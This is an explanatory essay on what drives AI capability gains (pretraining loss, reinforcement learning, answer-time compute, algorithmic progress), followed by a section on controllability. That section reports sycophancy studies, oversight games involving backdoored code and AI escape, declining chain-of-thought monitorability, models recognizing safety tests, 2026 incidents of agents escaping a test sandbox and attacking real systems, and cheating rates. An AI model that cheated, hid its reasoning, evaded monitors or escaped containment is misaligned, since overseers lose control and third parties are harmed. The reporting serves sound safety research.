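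Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than it would be for a single score, because every model is tested on the same code. If the sample is unusually easy or hard, all the losses shift in the same direction and the differences between them change less.

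Mowshowitz mentions a more specific concern, that the chart doesn't correct for changes in how text is split into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good.

Suppose the new vocabulary split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.958, instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's actual loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of 0.054 rather than the apparent 0.006. An uncorrected change in vocabulary could therefore have caused much of the apparent stall after GPT-4. It could not have caused the fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI had since gone back to shorter tokens.

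Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. OpenAI's chart compares models trained on different text by their loss on a fixed sample. Patel and Han also varied the training text in their own study, so they avoided this problem by comparing benchmark scores instead.

To check whether the choice of test text matters, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 openly released models on nine collections of web text, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in vocabulary. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and his estimate of how loss relates to ability hardly depended on which kind he used. This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain a drop as large as OpenAI's. But a developer that sharply increased the share of code in its training data in a single year could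 still have lowered its loss on code more than its loss on other text. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, who objects to using loss as the basis for a limit, published Anthropic's own curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than the ones before it and is clearly more capable overall than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

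Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. The companies also split text into tokens differently.

Comparing published losses per token can be misleading. Suppose two developers test their models on the same file of 1,000 characters. The first developer's tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. The second's splits it into 330 tokens, and the loss is 0.70 per token, or 231 in total. The second model has the lower loss per token but predicts the file slightly worse. Dividing each total by the number of characters would put the losses in the same unit, but the developers would still have to use the same file.

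The slopes also depend on the units, because shorter tokens shrink every change in the loss per token along with the loss itself. The units cancel out in the ratio between a company's earlier and later slopes, so one can compare ratios like METR's 7.1 between companies.

According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Gains did not stall across the whole industry, though Anthropic's did pause, since oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had about the same loss.

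The difference between the companies supports the idea of a backlog at OpenAI, since a backlog would cause a sharp break there and not at a competitor that had kept improving its base models. But OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic also seems to have sped up. That speedup could come from something the companies have in common, such as help from AI, or from one very good model in November.

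### Why capability indices show no break

If pretraining sped up so much, one would expect test scores to rise faster too. METR looked for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in its own index, MCI, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found no break in trend in either index in early 2026.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI's models rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, a rate of 12 points a year. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of 15 points a year since December. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the difference between the two rates means little.

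Progress on the indices did speed up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability accelerated around when developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist adds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 but for Anthropic only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI-assisted research. nostalgebraist suspects that it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted a year after OpenAI.

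On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the mismatch, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Better use of extra tokens raises benchmark scores even if the base model's loss stays the same. ECI and MCI let models write at length, so they reflect both abilities, and the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Their gains in 2024 and 2025 would then have come mostly from better use of extra tokens, and those in 2026 more from pretraining, while the combined score rose steadily.

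METR published this as a research note, a format it uses for rough and speculative work. One of Epoch AI's findings fits the idea. The measure that did not accelerate in 2024 was based on the benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they have less room to benefit from working longer. Epoch AI suggests a related reason, that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

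The explanation also requires that gains from extra tokens happened to slow down at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved people and computing power from extra tokens to pretraining. If it didn't, the steady indices are a reason to suspect that the loss curve exaggerates the change, or that the indices no longer register improvements at the top. According to the title of METR's capability update, abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

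Tests that require an immediate answer, with no written reasoning, could help decide between these possibilities. If METR's explanation is right, the scores of OpenAI's models on such tests should have stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then risen sharply during 2026.

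## How much progress comes from sources other than larger pretraining?

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released three models with almost the same pretraining loss and very different abilities. Kaplan uses them to argue that loss doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable. The capability scores in his post come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the table, the losses and AECI scores are from 机器之心, and the public ECI scores are from Epoch AI, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

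| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on the public one. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, beat GPT-4o by only 9 or 10 points. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound.

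The comparison holds loss constant, but several things changed between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, let the models write much more before answering, and had another year to improve its post-training data. GPT-4.5 never got the same treatment, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how well its larger base model would have done with it.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own code, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The pattern continued in 2026: between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8 points.

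### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model usually writes several solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the solutions fail or all succeed, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

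The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little compute the gains could take at first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scores 139.7 on the public ECI, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, scores 133.1. By DeepSeek's figures, R1's extra training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 took. The gap in scores probably understates the gain, because DeepSeek had used outputs from an early R1 to train V3.

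These gains may come to require more compute. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord, describes how developers turned to reinforcement learning after multiplying pretraining compute by a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Ord worries that the model learns very little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and a model may write 10,000 tokens to earn it. In pretraining, at a loss of 0.99, 10,000 tokens carry about 14,000 bits. This ratio exaggerates reinforcement learning's disadvantage, because most of the pretraining bits concern incidental wording, while the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants.

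The largest public study of how returns to reinforcement learning scale is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, the score is 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours. It rises to 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds about three points.

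A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run forecast the second half well. Many choices of method changed only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, while some changed the ceiling itself. A larger model had a higher ceiling than a small one and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other.

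Reinforcement learning could still produce gains after reaching a ceiling on one set of problems, because a developer can move on to harder ones. The experiments were also small, since 100,000 GPU-hours is well under a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute.

Ord used OpenAI's published results for o1 and o3 to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with those from more computation at answer time. Matching the gain from 100 times more answer-time computation took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In earlier estimates, a 100-fold increase in training computation matched a 1,000-fold increase in answer-time computation. Together, these figures imply that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, the usual step from one whole-numbered GPT to the next.

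Developers could manage the first few tenfold increases in reinforcement learning because they started from so little. If Ord is right, progress should have slowed once reinforcement learning became a large part of the budget. The public ECI shows no slowdown up to July 2026. OpenAI's standard models rose from 153.3 in December 2025 to 161.1 in July, or 13 to 14 points a year. But Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss was also falling about seven times faster by then, so better base models may have made up for weaker returns to reinforcement learning.

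### More computation at answer time

A trained model can use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and choosing among them. Choosing works best when a program can recognize a correct answer. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Without such a program, the model can choose its most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised DeepSeek's AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%.

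The effects of reinforcement learning and answer-time computation are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. Most comparisons measure both at once. In July 2025, for instance, the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The reasoning version scores 144.8 on the public ECI, and the other scores 139.0.

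Comparing OpenAI's standard models with their "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, comes closer to isolating the second effect. The scores below are also from Epoch AI.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

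At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the largest of these gains equals less than three months of progress. The gains seem to be growing, which would make sense if newer models are better at using extra computation, but each score is uncertain by two or three points. Gains on particular tests can be larger but still require much more computation. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzle test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

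Extra computation at answer time costs money for every question, whereas a larger training run is a one-time expense. The extra computation therefore suits a few valuable problems, such as open questions in mathematics, much better than everyday use by millions of people.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute or data, through better model designs, training procedures or training text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which makes training nearly three times as efficient each year.

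According to tmychow's post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, models from mid-2024 such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed at least as well. The post attributes this to better data late in training, synthetic examples of instructions, and training on human and AI feedback.

GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126.2 on the public ECI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released three years later, used about half as many operations for pretraining and scores 149.2. Reinforcement learning and longer answers account for some of the 23-point difference. DeepSeek may also have trained on text written by larger models, whose training compute isn't included in its total.

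Many of these efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the main innovations one at a time in small experiments and found that together they explained less than a 10-fold gain. Further innovations described in other papers added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Transformers' loss falls faster as compute grows, so their advantage is small in small models and very large at the frontier. Including this effect, the researchers could account for a factor of 6,930.

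The saving in compute from Chinchilla's rule also grows with scale. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the formulas from the earlier sections imply that a model with the best split between size and data reaches Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute. If developers had kept following Kaplan and colleagues' advice from Gopher up to 1,000 times its compute, about that of Grok 4, a model with the best split would reach the same predicted loss as theirs with one-fourteenth of the compute.

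It is therefore misleading to credit each gain to either scale or methods alone. A developer who kept to small models would have seen little of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured, and scaling up the methods of 2012 would have achieved much less for the same money.

机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that most of the growth in ability now comes from algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better methods takes enormous numbers of experiments. So even a company whose training runs have stopped growing may need more chips each year.

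### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study of 19 open models estimates how fast models improve when pretraining doesn't. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They include every openly released reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was too large for his machine. Using the base models' losses, he fitted

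ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the constant c), with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best scores among open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so ability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

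That 6.9 covers everything that doesn't show up in the loss, including reinforcement learning, longer answers and training aimed at the benchmarks. Larger runs account for only part of the remaining 48%, because better data and designs also lower the loss.

The result may not carry over to closed models. Open developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so their post-training may improve faster or more cheaply than at a company that has to find each method itself. The straight-line formula also assumes that a year of better post-training adds the same number of points to a weak base as to a strong one, but Khatri and colleagues found that larger models gain more.

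OpenAI's record suggests that the share of progress from sources other than larger pretraining varies. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, but GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the public ECI. That nearly matches the 29-point rise in the best score from any developer over the same period, March 2023 to December 2025. In 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell quickly, the share was presumably much lower. It depends on where a company puts its effort, and a company barred from lowering its loss would put its effort elsewhere.

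### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. The best-fitting break was a 90% increase in the growth rate in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, slightly too late to have caused the ECI break, but the date of a break fitted to a few dozen noisy scores can easily be off by some months.

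In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, they gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

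WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, possibly because of its restrictive conditions. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

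nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's alone. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speedup instead, one would expect a company that had both reinforcement learning and AI assistance to have sped up twice. But each company sped up once.

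The public scores fit this fairly well. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's scores rose at close to the reasoning trend's 14 points a year in the first half of 2026, with no clear second speedup, although OpenAI also has coding agents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length, is an awkward case for nostalgebraist's argument. It came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from the previous October, but Anthropic's best score rose by only 5 points over the next seven months. Nostalgebraist can be right only if Anthropic used a modest amount of reinforcement learning at first and scaled it up months later. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would settle this.

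### How far does scaling explain progress since 2022?

Two rough methods suggest that a little over half of the progress since late 2024 came from sources other than better pretraining. The first attributes the difference between Epoch AI's two trends, which is 8 of the 14 points gained each year (57%), to whatever arrived with reasoning models. Ivanov's method attributes 52% of progress to everything except lower loss.

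Larger runs are only part of that half. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for log 5/(log 5 + log 3), or about 59%, of their combined growth. Larger pretraining runs would then explain between a quarter and a third of recent progress on the index, or 15% to 40% allowing for Ivanov's margin of error. By the same arithmetic, they would explain about 60% of progress before reasoning models arrived.

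These shares don't measure how much progress would remain without larger runs. Each source makes the others more effective, since a larger model gains more from reinforcement learning and good methods help more at larger scale. Pachocki goes further, arguing that the other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. If the base model already contained most of what o3 could do, the rise from GPT-4o to o3 is compatible with his view. But it also shows that a developer can leave a great deal of ability unused in a base model for a year or more, and that the amount can't be inferred from the pretraining loss.

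Larger pretraining runs were probably the main cause of progress until 2024 and have accounted for less than half of it since. Most progress still depends on scaling in the broader sense of using more computation for pretraining, reinforcement learning, generating answers and running experiments.

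## Do models become harder to control as they grow more capable?

Some parts of controlling models get harder as the models grow more capable, but others don't. In independent tests, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less often than most other models. But frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and they can do more damage when they misbehave. Researchers have studied how scale affects control since 2022, starting with undesirable behaviors that got worse as models grew.

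### Flattery and trick questions

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic told models what a user thought about subjects such as politics, where there is no correct answer, and then asked the models about those subjects. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, up to the largest tested, which had 52 billion parameters. Researchers call this sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human ratings did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

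*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that Google's PaLM models also became more sycophantic as they grew. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. The researchers also showed the models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. Sycophancy may increase with size because larger models are better at working out which answer the user would prefer.

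The researchers then trained the models briefly on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. For the largest model, this took six hours on 512 chips. Sycophancy on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%. The larger models, which had been more sycophantic before this training, were easier to correct. They stopped accepting false sums, while the smallest model began to accept all of them, perhaps because it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

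*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a first or second. Several winning tasks tested whether a model follows instructions. One asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including the typing errors, and another told them to treat π as 462. People found the tasks easy, but larger models more often ignored the prompt and relied on what they had learned in pretraining. On other tasks, models copied faulty reasoning common in human writing, or solved an easier problem that resembled the real one.

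Many of these trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on larger models, and on six of the 11, performance began to improve again. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the others. But McKenzie and colleagues also found that when a prompt told models to ignore any instructions that came later in the text, performance first improved with scale and then declined. So a trend in small models doesn't reliably show whether larger models will do better or worse.

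### Can a weaker overseer control a stronger model?

People can easily check whether a model has accepted a false sum, but oversight is harder when they can't fully judge the model's work themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people worked on difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People with this help did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without help. The chatbot's mistakes weren't deliberate attempts to mislead anyone.

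Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2023 whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones to see whether the students could outdo their teachers. Burns and colleagues measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong student's score when it trains on correct answers instead of the weak teacher's. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between them. The students consistently beat their teachers. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after training on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, using a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. Students recovered much less of the gap when they learned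 to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers train models to behave well.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how much a gap in ability matters when the stronger model works against its overseer. Models played four games, each between a guard and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for malicious behavior hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

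Each model received one rating as a guard, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H, on the Elo scale used in chess:

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

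The paper also studies chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Each link covers a smaller gap, but the chain fails if any link fails. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as a guard and one to its rating as an opponent, guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability, and the final model is 800 points ahead of the first guard. By the paper's formula, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two links 25%, four links 33%, and eight links 27%. If guards have no advantage over opponents of equal ability, adding links lowers the chance of success.

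The table shows the predicted success rates for the best chain when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability.

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Whose rating rises faster with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Yet as models became more capable, overseers improved faster than their opponents in three of the four games, so the low odds of successful oversight were mainly due to overseers being far behind. On this evidence, control depends on whether trustworthy overseers can keep up with the models they oversee.

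The percentages are rough because they depend on the fitted lines. In the actual games of Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest guards. More capable opponents were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding it. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that pretends to escape in a story may act differently from one with a real opportunity to escape.

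### Do more capable models fail more erratically?

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different problem from one that makes random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

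The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions require longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the result.

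On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently than small ones, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Total error fell as models grew in both cases. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. For example, if total error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while variance stays at 0.10, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

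Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would make a deliberate AI takeover less likely, but accidents are hard to test for. A fault that occurs at random in one attempt out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of being missed by 100 tests. Averaging over many attempts makes answers more consistent, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

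*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by some of the same researchers, presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason.

The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* had clearly defined goals. Hägele and colleagues warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve, because a capable model will learn exactly what the training rewards. For example, training might reward an agent for passing a test that it can pass by cheating.

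### Why models' written reasoning is becoming less useful

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Researchers from several competing AI companies and other organizations called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more misbehavior when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions. Frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

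Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best if the model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult and can't easily tailor the text to whoever is reading it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI, examined both conditions. Models with a lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some changes in model design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows.

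This is the most direct evidence that scaling itself weakens a means of control, because developers scale up pretraining to lower the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also call their two measures imperfect, since models that can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, or can disguise the reasoning they write, may not do so.

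OpenAI has also published more reassuring results. Models told to control the form or content of their reasoning did surprisingly badly. Larger models did somewhat better, but the advantage leveled off, and control quickly declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. The decline with post-training is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can increase control. Perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards. In an experiment published on METR's *Notes* page, a little training in following instructions about the reasoning itself raised average control across four models from 2.9% to a still low 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training.

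Monitoring already seems to be getting harder with the newest models. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on Astra, which says that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. The post predicts that monitoring models' reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, and argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan.

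The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has seen a similar decline across the industry. Its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI systems. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to the institute's blog post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

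In August 2025, by contrast, METR reported that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. The two results come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure the size of the decline, but they are consistent with monitoring having become harder since then.

### Can models recognize a safety test?

Developers also rely on tests before release, which are informative only if a model behaves the same way in real use. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor published a study in METR's *Notes* covering 19 tests of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what people intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds of test apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was bait.

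A model that can distinguish an alignment test from an ability test can't necessarily distinguish either from real work, and it may not act on what it notices. But a model with a reason to behave well only when someone is checking would need to recognize tests, so good results on alignment tests become less reassuring as models get better at recognizing them. More realistic tests would help, though testers would have to keep improving the realism as models improve.

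### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the controlled environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

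AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access to test their hacking skills, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the incident "one of several across the sector". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

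These incidents show that the consequences of misbehavior grow as models become more capable. A language model from 2022 trying to find out how a test was scored could not have broken into another company's systems. The incidents don't show that newer models are more likely to misbehave, because nobody ran the same tests on older models with the same access. Containment also failed in the Hugging Face case, since the agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate. Better security can correct some such failures, as AISI's changes were meant to do, but it has to keep improving as models become better at getting around it.

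### Evidence that control is improving

The best evidence on the other side comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which in early December published tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. The figures for the first, second, fifth and sixth models in the table are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
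|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were near the bottom. Astra, one of the most capable models, came first, so greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to more cheating. The results don't show that scale reduces cheating either, because the models also differ in age, developer and post-training. Developers' choices in training seem to matter more than ability alone.

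Results also depend on the test. In July, AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These models may have been older than the ones that did best in Gray Swan's tests, and models may cheat more on hacking tasks than in ordinary work.

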